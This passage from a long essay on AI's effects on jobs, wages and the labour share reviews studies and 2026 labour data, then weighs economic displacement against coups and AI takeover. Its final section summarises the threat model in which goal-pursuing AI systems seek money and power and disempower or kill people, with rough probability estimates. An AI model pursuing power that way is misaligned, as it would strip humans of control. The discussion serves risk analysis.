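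New work has also become less helpful to middle-wage workers. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in factories and offices that paid middling wages. Since 1980, it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. For workers without a college education, new jobs in personal care and health services have largely replaced new factory and office jobs.

Autor and colleagues then used patents to study where new work comes from. They classified a patent as automation if its text resembled a description of what workers in an occupation do, and as augmentation if it resembled a description of what the occupation produces. A patent could count as both. For example, a patent for an automatic mail-processing machine counts as automation because it resembles the tasks of mail handlers, while one for a method of strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation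 because it improves what a nail technician can sell.

Occupations with many augmentation patents gained more new titles and more jobs, while those with many automation patents lost jobs and gained no extra new titles. Autor and colleagues found the same pattern when they used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents, which they did to check that the inventions came before the changes in work. Automation also seems to have reduced labour demand more strongly since 1980 than before, while the benefit from augmentation did not grow, although they say their measures are too crude to settle this.

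New tasks therefore depend on customer demand and on inventions that make human work more valuable, and automation does not automatically bring them. New job titles appeared more slowly in occupations affected by competition from China, and faster in occupations whose services were in greater demand because of population changes. Some new work, such as drama therapy, comes more from changing tastes and incomes than from machines. These sources of work could survive better AI, as long as customers still want a person to do the work.

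### The labour share

The labour share is another measure of this contest. In the example with 100 tasks, it falls from 60% to 56%, because people lose six tasks to automation and gain only two new ones. Higher productivity raises both wages and machine owners' income, so it does not restore the workers' share.

The labour share in American business outside farming was 65% in the early 1950s (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). It was still about 63% in 2000 but fell to around 57% in the early 2010s. It has averaged about 55.6% so far this decade (UA.News, *Labor’s share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). Most of the fall has come since 2000, and the series is much less stable than Kulveit and colleagues' figure of around 60% for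 over a century.

Small movements in the labour share between quarters mean little, because the figures are revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put the share for the second quarter of 2026 at 52.9%, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026). Since 53.0% was a record low three months later, the Bureau must have revised the earlier figure upwards. The downward direction is clearer, as the share was lower than a year earlier in each of the last five quarters, according to *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database.

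Hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation over the past year, while output per hour rose by 2.1%. Automation is not the only possible cause of the long decline. Daily Sabah also names weaker unions and the movement of well-paid factory work to cheaper countries.

Economists also dispute how much of the decline in labour's share of income is real. A self-employed café owner's income is partly pay for her work and partly profit from her equipment, and statisticians have to guess how to divide it. In 2013, Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin attributed about a third of the fall in the official American labour share to the way statisticians divided self-employed income.

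How statisticians count software and research is a larger problem. Suppose a firm sells goods worth $200 and pays $100 to its production staff and $20 to programmers who write software for its own use. If statisticians treat the software as a running cost, output is $200 and the labour share is 60%. If they treat it as an investment, output is $220 and the labour share is 54.5%, although nobody's pay has changed. American statisticians have moved to the second method. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argued in 2020 that this treatment of intellectual property explains the entire long-run decline in the labour share.

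Their argument makes the fall look less like a sudden loss of bargaining power, but the fall is still relevant to AI. Software can earn money for its owner for years after the programmers have been paid. If AI firms earn more and more income this way, a measure that leaves it out would exclude much of what people worried about economic irrelevance want to track.

### Workers and horses

Leontief's comparison of workers with horses suggests that a long period of rising demand can end suddenly. According to Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the number of working horses in Britain peaked at about 3.25 million in 1901, some seventy years after the first intercity railway opened. Trains had taken over long journeys, but horses still carried goods to and from the station, ploughed fields and worked in mines. By 1924 there were fewer than two million working horses.

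The decline in the United States was even steeper. Farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960, while the number of tractors rose from about 250,000 to more than 4.5 million. Trains had replaced horses in some tasks and made them more useful in others. Cars, lorries and tractors replaced horses in nearly all their remaining tasks, and hardly any new tasks for them appeared. Clark points out that there was always some wage at which horses could have stayed in work, but that wage no longer covered their feed.

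In 1900, an observer could have cited seventy years of railways as proof that engines create work for horses, which motor vehicles later displaced. The comparison with horses is therefore a good reason not to assume that workers are safe because earlier machines helped them. It also fits the models of full automation, in which human wages depend on the cost of machines.

People can learn far more new tasks than horses could. German factory workers, for example, moved from routine tasks to more complex ones, and young people changed what they studied. But learning helps only while people can learn tasks that machines cannot do more cheaply.

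Horses were also property, and farmers who no longer needed them bred fewer and sold many for slaughter. Employers do not control the size of the human population, and people can own the machines that replace them. But the poorer half of American households own about 1% of the shares held by households, so many workers replaced by machines would lose their wages and receive little of the profit.

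Leontief himself stressed that people, unlike horses, can vote. Germany's experience partly supports his confidence, because laws that make dismissal expensive probably encouraged firms to retrain their workers. But those laws did not stop the decline in manufacturing jobs, and the state that passed them still needed its workers. The horse comparison is therefore more convincing as a forecast of wages than of people's fate, which also depends on what they own and whether their votes still count.

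### Whether new tasks will keep going to people

Optimists and pessimists can accept this history and still disagree about AI. People recovered from earlier automation largely because new tasks appeared that they did better than machines. Optimists expect this to continue, since people have found new things to want whenever machines made old ones cheaper. Autor and colleagues note that jobs in farming, textiles and mining disappeared while work in medicine, software, finance and entertainment expanded.

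Pessimists reply that earlier machines could do only what somebody had designed them to do. People could learn a new task first, and engineers might need decades to build a machine for it. AI that learns as well as people do could take over a new task as soon as it appeared. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) accept that automation has historically moved people towards work where they had a comparative advantage, but they think robots controlled by AGI could also automate all physical labour.

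In the example with 100 tasks, labour demand would fall by 8.2% instead of 4.9% if AI did both new tasks. Only cheaper production could then make up for the tasks workers lose. Wages might still not fall, because better AI could also make the productivity effect larger.

The speed of displacement matters even if people keep their advantage in new tasks. The 60% of jobs with new titles accumulated over 78 years, so many workers could retire from old occupations while their children entered new ones. If AI displaced as many people in ten years, most of them would have to change occupation mid-career, which the German workers whose plants closed found hard.

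Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the US Congressional Budget Office, expects significant job losses over the next couple of decades but thinks most of the people affected will find new work. He said in the Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* that AI's effects on the labour market so far are very poor predictors of its effects in five to fifteen years.

The census index would not directly show a shift of new tasks from people to machines. It records the jobs people report, so Autor and colleagues could not measure tasks that went to machines from the start. If AI began doing most new tasks, the index would gain fewer titles, and the Bureau might need several years to notice.

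## What AI has done to jobs and pay so far

Monthly surveys of employers and households would show a large fall in labour demand long before the census index of job titles did. In the United States, they show a sluggish labour market but no collapse. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers have still added about 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, compared with 9,700 a month in 2025 and 166,000 a month in 2023 and 2024.

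Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4.0%, from 4.5% a year earlier, because the workforce is shrinking. Baby boomers are retiring and the Trump administration has restricted immigration. The Standard's *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4.0%* (2026) cites economists' estimates that the country now needs between zero and 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with its working-age population. In 2024 it needed more than 150,000.

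The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it could miss displaced workers who have stopped looking. But the number of people outside the workforce who want a job fell by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. Employers had 7.7 million vacancies in October, more than one for every unemployed person, and new claims for unemployment benefit recently fell to their lowest level in 57 years.

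Real pay has probably stagnated. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that average hourly earnings rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by about 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought about 0.7% less. But in the official productivity statistics, which also count bonuses and benefits, hourly pay after inflation was 1.0% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier.

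AI has also created some jobs in building data centres and making chips. According to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*, manufacturers have added 117,000 jobs since December 2025, partly because of investment in AI. Over a slightly longer period, banks, insurers and other financial firms have cut 129,000 jobs. Finance uses AI heavily, but high interest rates also hurt the industry by discouraging borrowing, so these cuts alone don't show that AI replaced anyone.

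*What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, compares unemployment in early 2026 with 2022. It rose by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. If AI were the main cause of weak hiring, unemployment should have risen most in the occupations whose tasks AI can do. However, official surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so the comparison leaves out anyone who has never had one, including graduates looking for their first job. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

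### Young workers in exposed occupations

The clearest sign of lost work is among people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They kept only firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that new ADP clients would not look like new jobs. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each task is to automation by language models.

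Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed of five groups of occupations. Among people aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 employed at the start). Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this gap, which by the same measure was 15% in July 2025.

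About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in other occupations, so it does not mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. The gap also has little effect on total employment. Of every 1,000 workers in the sample, fewer than 100 were aged 22 to 25, and about 57% of those were in exposed occupations. A 19% gap in that group amounts to about 12 missing jobs, or little more than 1% of the total. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

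Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Young workers left or lost their jobs less often than before, and this drop was at least as large where exposure to AI was highest as where it was lowest. The loss is easy to overlook because layoff counts do not include graduates who were never hired.

The effect of AI on jobs also seems to depend on how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its AI model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with Claude. Employers have cut back on young staff in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation above the average on this measure (roughly the top sixth) than in occupations at the average. In occupations where people work together with Claude, employment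 held steady or grew, especially among workers over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge, which is most of what new graduates have, more easily than knowledge gained from experience.

Base pay grew at a similar rate in occupations exposed to AI and in other occupations. This is only weak evidence that AI has not harmed workers, because base pay leaves out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Employers may also find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to cut the salaries of existing staff.

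### Interest rates, education and the pandemic

Critics quickly offered other explanations. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, while others pointed to remote work or overhiring by technology firms during the pandemic (Fortune, 2026). The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. According to two papers cited by SIEPR, hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall between those two dates.

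Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explained young people's weaker job growth in AI-exposed occupations by comparing occupations that are similarly sensitive to rates. Young people's employment grew by 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth before this adjustment, and by 17.8 points less after it. The gap also remained when they excluded technology firms or allowed for remote work, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

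The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference shrank from about 18 points to 9. In the sample that starts in 2021 it shrank to 6, a gap that could be due to chance. Employers may want fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, such as poor teaching during the pandemic. But AI may itself be the reason, in which case the adjustment removes part of its effect. Young people also lost ground in exposed occupations with few graduates, such as clerical work, which suggests that worse education is not the whole explanation.

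The pandemic distorted the starting point too. Exposed occupations, many of which people could do from home, gained about 13 points on the least exposed occupations by mid-2020. They had lost this advantage by November 2022. A return to normal would have ended there, but they fell about 17 points further behind.

A more serious problem is that ADP's clients may not resemble the rest of the country. They tend to be larger firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations grew to 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in a large government survey, where the margin of error includes zero. In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of their revised results, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace most of this discrepancy to education, health care and public administration. Government administrative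 records do show a similar pattern by age and industry. The decline is probably real, but 19% may well be too high for the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to know how much of the decline AI caused.

### Studies that found little effect

The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) uses job advertisements instead of payrolls to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI from 2018 to 2025. Advertisements in the more exposed occupations declined relative to the others, but the decline began before ChatGPT and the gap stopped growing after 2023. If AI were gradually replacing workers, the gap should have kept growing as AI improved. Within exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior roles rose and fell roughly together.

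Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab measured how fast the mix of occupations across the whole workforce had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They wrote for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs most at risk, but they found broad stability. The mix was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, though most of the shift was already under way in 2021, according to Fortune's *The AI jobs apocalypse is not yet upon us* (2025).

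Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 7,000 Danish workplaces at the end of 2024 about their use of AI chatbots, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, accountants and teachers. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay and hours had changed for chatbot users and non-users since the tools arrived. The average effect was almost exactly zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2%.

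Danish workers had nevertheless changed how they worked. Where employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, supplied them and provided training, 93% of workers had tried one and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. Most users spent the saved time on other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as checking what the chatbot had written. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. However, too few switched to affect average earnings, and some might have found better jobs without a chatbot.

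Humlum and Vestergaard also found a decline in early-career employment in exposed Danish occupations, similar to the American one. But the Danish decline was no larger in workplaces that had encouraged chatbots than in those that hadn't.

| Study | Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls to June 2026 | More and less exposed occupations, by age | 19% gap at ages 22 to 25, none for experienced workers |
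| New York Fed | US job advertisements to 2025 | More and less exposed occupations, junior and senior roles | Decline began before ChatGPT, no junior–senior split |
| Yale Budget Lab | US occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release | Pace of change before and after ChatGPT | No clear disruption |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish pay and hours to December 2024 | Users and non-users of chatbots | Average effects above 2% ruled out |

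### Why the results differ

The Yale and Stanford results are compatible, because a loss of about 1% of jobs, all among people in their early twenties, would hardly change the national mix of occupations. According to Fortune's *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real* (2025), Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab accepts that AI may have "very specific impacts in very targeted populations" but thinks the economic slowdown matters more for most young people looking for work.

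The New York Fed's results are harder to reconcile with the payroll study, because both should show weaker demand for beginners. One possible reason for the difference is that advertisements don't always lead to hires. Firms can leave an advertised job open for months, and AI makes it easier to write advertisements for jobs they may never fill. Also, if experienced applicants took more of the junior jobs, young people's employment would fall even if the number of junior advertisements stayed the same.

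The two studies also define exposure differently. GPT-4 rated what AI could do, whereas the New York Fed's measure is based on what people use Claude for and gives a score of zero to occupations that employ 40% of workers. This difference probably explains only part of the disagreement, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results with several measures, including one based on the use of Claude.

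The Danish comparison could miss an effect that reaches every firm in an industry. Suppose one translation agency adopts a chatbot and takes customers from one that hasn't. Both stop recruiting, the first because it needs fewer translators and the second because it has less work. A comparison of the two would show no effect, even though AI had reduced hiring at both. Firms may also stop recruiting because they expect to use AI later. Either explanation would fit the Danish decline in early-career jobs, but so would a cause unrelated to AI.

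SIEPR points out that once Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for other influences, the decline in young people's jobs became noticeable only in 2024. The Danish records end in December of that year, before AI systems could complete long tasks on their own. They are good evidence that early chatbots did not reduce users' pay or hours, but they cannot rule out larger effects in 2025 and 2026.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

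Layoff announcements suggest a larger role for AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. According to a summary by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, *Американцы потеряли больше 200 тысяч рабочих мест из-за внедрения ИИ* (2026), employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, 28% of that month's total. They attributed 142,393 to it from January to November, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The total since 2023, when Challenger began listing AI as a separate reason, is 214,218.

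Employers announced 692,510 job cuts for all reasons in the first 11 months of 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). More than half of the fall came from government, which had made exceptionally large cuts in 2025. The cuts attributed to AI in 2026 amount to fewer than one for every 1,000 people in work.

Challenger's monthly figures also vary too much to measure well how much work AI is taking over. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. Their use of AI cannot have changed that much so quickly, so the count largely depends on when a few big companies make announcements. Some announced cuts take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

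Employers also have reasons to blame AI for layoffs it didn't cause. The economist Greg Daco told CBS News (*AI job cuts are rising*, 2026) that investors generally dislike layoffs but welcome them as part of an AI strategy. A company that had hired too many people, or whose sales were falling, would therefore rather attribute its layoffs to AI. Other companies cut staff to pay for AI. If a firm dismisses 3,000 people to free up money for data centres, they lose their jobs because of AI, but AI isn't doing their work, and the firm may have to hire again once the investment is complete.

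Stated reasons can also understate AI's effect, because companies seldom announce that they have decided not to hire. The head of Bartesian, a Chicago company that makes cocktail machines, told the Associated Press that AI had let him limit hiring without layoffs. He now needs fewer senior executives and more junior staff to manage the AI tools, which is the opposite of the pattern in the payroll records. Senior executives have fallen from half of his staff to a tenth in five years.

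Technology companies made most of the earlier announcements, but in November insurers and makers of consumer goods also cited AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). If AI is starting to replace workers more widely, employment in those industries should fall over the next few years while their output holds up.

Goldman Sachs has tried to estimate the overall effect without relying on what employers say. According to CBS News, the bank calculated in spring 2026 that AI had reduced job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. Ordinary revisions to the official job figures can obscure an effect that small. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recently lowered its estimate of September job growth by 57,000.

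### Finding another job

For people who lose their jobs, how quickly they find work matters as much as the number of layoffs. Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs study of more than 15,000 Americans who lost their jobs between 2016 and 2025. The official survey behind the study did not record whether AI was the cause, so the bank's economist Pierfrancesco Mei scored each person on how exposed their occupation was to AI, how widely their industry used it, and whether the employer had abolished the position. He classed the 30% with the highest scores as probably displaced by AI.

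Among people laid off since 2025, those in this group took about a month longer than others to find work and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be jobless a year later. The delay was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over and three for younger people. Mei found no significant difference before 2023, which suggests that these occupations had not always been harder to return to. But a score cannot show why any particular person was laid off, and technology firms, which use AI most, also reduced hiring for other reasons after the pandemic.

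In the Stanford study, young people have more trouble getting a first job in an exposed occupation, while in the Goldman study, older people who lose such a job have more trouble replacing it.

Losing a job to technology can hurt workers long after they find a new one. WTOP News' *Perder tu trabajo a manos de la IA deja otras cicatrices duraderas* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which Goldman's economists followed workers whose occupations had lost ground to new technology since 1980. Ten years later, their real incomes were 10 percentage points below those of workers who had not been displaced. Workers who retrained did better, and those who lost their jobs in a recession did worse.

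Workers in exposed occupations may also be losing bargaining power while they still have jobs. People often get a pay rise by moving to another employer or threatening to, but Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, find that rates of finding and switching jobs have fallen more for exposed workers than for others since language models arrived. They also find that the faster wage growth associated with AI has weakened markedly.

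### Faster tasks and finished products

Experiments show that AI can greatly speed up individual tasks. SIEPR describes an experiment in which programmers with an AI coding tool finished a task 56% faster, and a call centre study in which an AI assistant helped staff solve 15% more problems per hour. Such gains could lead a firm to employ far fewer people, but only if the rest of its work speeds up too.

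Software is the best place to test this, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the firm did not have to undo a larger share of them later. But a proposed change is only one step towards a product customers use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

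An example shows how these figures could fit together. Suppose a new release takes 100 hours of work, of which 36 go into writing code and 64 into deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the 36 hours become 13. The release now takes 77 hours, so the same team can produce 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could produce only 56% more.

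The firm could use this gain to produce more software or to employ fewer people. If it needed no more releases than before, it could manage with 23% fewer hours of work, which is a serious loss of jobs but far smaller than the increase in coding speed suggests. Downloads did not keep pace, which is a worse sign for programmers because higher productivity saves jobs only if customers want more of the product. The work that people still do in the other 64 hours also protects jobs, but an AI system that could review and test code as well would remove much of that protection.

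### Forecasts of job loss

Forecasts differ on how many people will lose their jobs and how quickly they will find new ones. In August 2025, Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would displace 6% to 7% of American workers within a decade but raise unemployment by only half a percentage point (Shibu, 2025, *Is AI Stealing Jobs From Young Workers?*). That is about 11 million people, or 1.1 million a year if the losses are evenly spread. At that rate, unemployment would rise by half a point if each person spent about nine months out of work, and by about 1.3 points if each spent two years.

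Karen Dynan, Doug Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner set out four scenarios in a 2026 working paper but chose not to say how likely each one is. The scenarios range from a moderate rise in output with little loss of work to much faster growth with persistently high unemployment. In one, according to the Harvard Gazette, about 3 million people, or roughly 2% of the workforce, are out of work because of AI at any given time. If each of them spent a year without work, 3 million people would lose their jobs to AI every year. By comparison, competition from Chinese imports eliminated an estimated 1.5 to 2 million US jobs in total between 2000 and 2007.

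In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. More than a year and a half later, unemployment is 4%, but the period he gave runs until 2030. Boston Consulting Group has projected that up to 15% of American jobs could disappear within five years.

Daron Acemoglu's productivity forecast is at the other extreme. Humlum and Vestergaard cite his prediction that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output from a given amount of labour and equipment. Over ten years, this would make the economy less than 1% more productive. Workers could still be harmed even if the gain is this small, because in his task framework the machines that harm them most are those only slightly cheaper than people.

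Elmendorf has warned that the calm of the past four years is weak evidence about which forecast is right. One reason is that many firms still use AI badly. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School estimates that AI could already automate or assist with 41% of work tasks, but he told the Harvard Gazette that only about a third of firms' experiments with it succeed. He expects firms to use it more as cheaper and more specialised AI agents arrive. Elmendorf thinks governments should prepare for large job losses because they might happen, much as people buy insurance.

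### What a general fall in labour demand would look like

Employment can fall because employers want fewer workers or because fewer people seek work. Wages help distinguish the two, because they tend to fall in the first case and rise in the second, when employers compete for scarce workers. The American figures for November 2026 are mixed, since workers are scarce and vacancies plentiful, but pay has not kept up with prices.

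If AI reduced demand for labour across the economy, vacancies would fall, job searches would take longer and real pay would drop in many occupations at once, while output kept growing. If output fell too, an ordinary recession would be a more likely cause. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would be a better guide than the unemployment rate, because it also falls when people without jobs stop looking for work, and few people in that age group are retired.

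Experienced workers would probably be the next to suffer. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the ADP figures every month, so it could show the gap spreading to people in their thirties and forties. It already shows a slight decline in highly exposed occupations across all ages. Employment in them was 0.2% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, while it grew by 0.6% in the least exposed occupations, according to ADP's economist Richardson. A rise in dismissals would be another early sign. California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) breaks down unemployment claims by how exposed the claimants' occupations are to AI.

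Pay in jobs that AI cannot do would be an especially useful sign of how far the problem has spread. As long as displaced office workers can move into these jobs without lowering wages there, employers still want more human work than they can get. If so many clerks retrained as carers and electricians that pay in those jobs fell too, the problem would have spread beyond a few exposed occupations. In Korinek and Suh's model, this crowding happens once machines can do most tasks.

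Higher interest rates could again make it hard to isolate AI's effect on jobs. Economists expect the Federal Reserve to raise its main rate to about 4.1% in December 2026. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics told the Associated Press that he expects job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in the first half of 2027, both because of higher rates and because companies will use AI for work that people used to do. Construction is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI, so if builders lose their jobs first, interest rates are probably the cause. AI would be the more likely cause if construction firms kept hiring while accounting firms and insurers let experienced staff go.

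## How the harms are weighed against each other

If experienced accountants and insurance staff started losing their jobs to AI in large numbers, governments would still have to decide how much time and money the problem deserved compared with coups, unfair benefit systems and uncontrollable AI. Writers who call one of these harms the most pressing often mean different things by "pressing".

### What makes a harm pressing

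A harm may be pressing because it is likely, severe, imminent or irreversible. People choosing what to work on also consider whether others are neglecting the problem and whether a good remedy exists. A harm often ranks high on one of these criteria and low on another. For example, flu is certain to return next winter, but most people who catch it recover, while a giant asteroid will almost certainly not hit the Earth this century but would do irreversible damage if it did.

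Kulveit and colleagues emphasise mainly severity and permanence, because they fear that people who lost their influence could never win it back. Jones's argument about weak links concerns likelihood and timing. Goldstein and Salib focus on whether the harm can be remedied, and they expect voters to tax the owners of machines if jobs disappear. Critics of automated decisions can point out that the harm has already happened and that lawyers know how to provide notice, reasons and appeals. Davidson, who ranks coups above a gradual loss of influence, stresses how long a dictatorship could last and how few people are working to prevent one.

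Much of the dispute is about what will happen rather than what matters. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. On both extinction and jobs, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They disagreed about whether the labour market would recover without government help, which evidence could eventually settle, and about whether the disruption was worth it, which also depends on values.

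Koçak and colleagues also found that opposing conclusions about jobs contradicted each other in only 37% of the pairs they compared, versus 82% for extinction. An optimist who expects new jobs and a pessimist who expects painful layoffs may both be right. But the study compares views of the same risk, so it doesn't explain why someone ranks one risk above another.

### A worked comparison

A simple sum can show how the tests interact. The numbers here are invented. Each harm has a chance of happening, a loss on a scale from 0 to 100, and a share of that loss that people could later correct. The score is the average loss that would remain:

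score = chance × loss × (1 − share correctable).

| Harm | Chance | Loss | Share correctable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic displacement | 30% | 50 | 50% | 7.5 |
| Unlawful seizure of power | 5% | 80 | 10% | 3.6 |
| Economic displacement, if easier to correct | 30% | 50 | 90% | 1.5 |

Displacement scores about twice as high as a seizure of power if people can correct half of it. If they can correct 90%, displacement scores 1.5 and ranks below a seizure of power. The two harms tie at 76%, so the ranking depends heavily on how well taxes and transfers would work. It also depends on the chance of a coup. If that chance is 10%, which is Davidson's rough estimate for the United States, a seizure of power would score 7.2, almost the same as displacement when people can correct half of it.

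A harm scores lower if a remedy is available, but for someone deciding what to work on, that remedy can be a reason to choose the problem. If a campaign for better unemployment insurance raised the correctable share of displacement from 50% to 60%, the score would fall by 1.5. If the same effort would cut the chance of a seizure of power from 5% to 4%, the score would fall by only 0.7, so the campaign would be the better choice. But if hardly anyone had worked on preventing coups, the easiest improvements might still be available. An effort that cut the chance to 2% would lower the score by 2.2.

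The sum also leaves out timing. A harm thirty years away may need less attention now than a smaller one due next year, provided people will still be able to prevent the distant one later.

### Wrongs that a sum leaves out

Some philosophers would object to adding up the harms even if everyone agreed on the numbers. The man who was correctly refused housing benefit, but given no reasons or chance to appeal, lost no benefit he was entitled to, so his case adds nothing to the total. Yet if the agency owed him reasons, it wronged him even though its decision was correct.

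Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that someone with illegitimate power over others dominates them even without using it. A general who seized power and then doubled everyone's income would still dominate the population, although a tally of income alone would count the coup as a benefit.

People can also use sums of harm to excuse wrongs. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI and the falling sky* that theories telling people to maximise the good can justify unethical means to distant goals. For instance, a government could cite the high score for displacement to justify abolishing appeals so that it could pay displaced workers faster.

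Consequentialists, who judge actions and rules by their results, can reply that fair procedures usually produce better results. Suppose a hearing costs $200, and one refusal in 100 is a mistake that costs the claimant $30,000. If hearings catch every mistake, they prevent an average loss of $300 per case, which is more than they cost. But if better software cut mistakes to one refusal in 1,000, the average loss prevented would fall to $30, and by this reasoning the agency should stop holding hearings. Someone who thinks claimants have a right to a hearing would keep them.

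A consequentialist can also count the wrong itself as a bad result. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar argument in 1982, that an assessment of outcomes should include whether people's rights are respected. The man refused housing benefit would then have a loss above zero. This narrows the disagreement but doesn't end it, because a government that wanted as few violations as possible might still unlawfully imprison one suspected plotter to prevent a coup that would imprison thousands. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights limit what anyone may do to a person, even to prevent more violations elsewhere.

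Giving procedure absolute priority would be hard to defend, and even Lazar doesn't give it that. Few people would leave a million families destitute to avoid one unexplained parking fine. The objection is more convincing as a limit on how governments may respond to job losses than as proof that every procedural failure is worse than losing a job.

### Takeover by misaligned AI

Many people who work on AI safety worry more about a takeover by misaligned AI than about either unemployment or human coups. Bales sets out the usual reasoning. Armies and businesses may give AI systems a good deal of control, and the systems may then come to outnumber people and outperform them in many fields. Some systems will pursue goals, and since money and power help with almost any goal, they may try to acquire as much of both as they can. Ensuring that their goals include respect for people is an unsolved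 technical problem.

A takeover in which AI systems actively seize power could leave people unable to feed themselves or build good lives, which Bales calls incapacitation. It could also end humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation, which he calls disenfranchisement. Economic irrelevance might lead to both without AI seizing power. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

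The main reason to rank takeover first is that it could kill everyone. If extinction has a 5% chance, a loss of 100 and no possibility of correction, it scores 5 on the invented scale, which is more than a seizure of power but less than displacement in the first row of the table. Davidson puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 10%, which would give extinction a score of 10 if every takeover ended that way.

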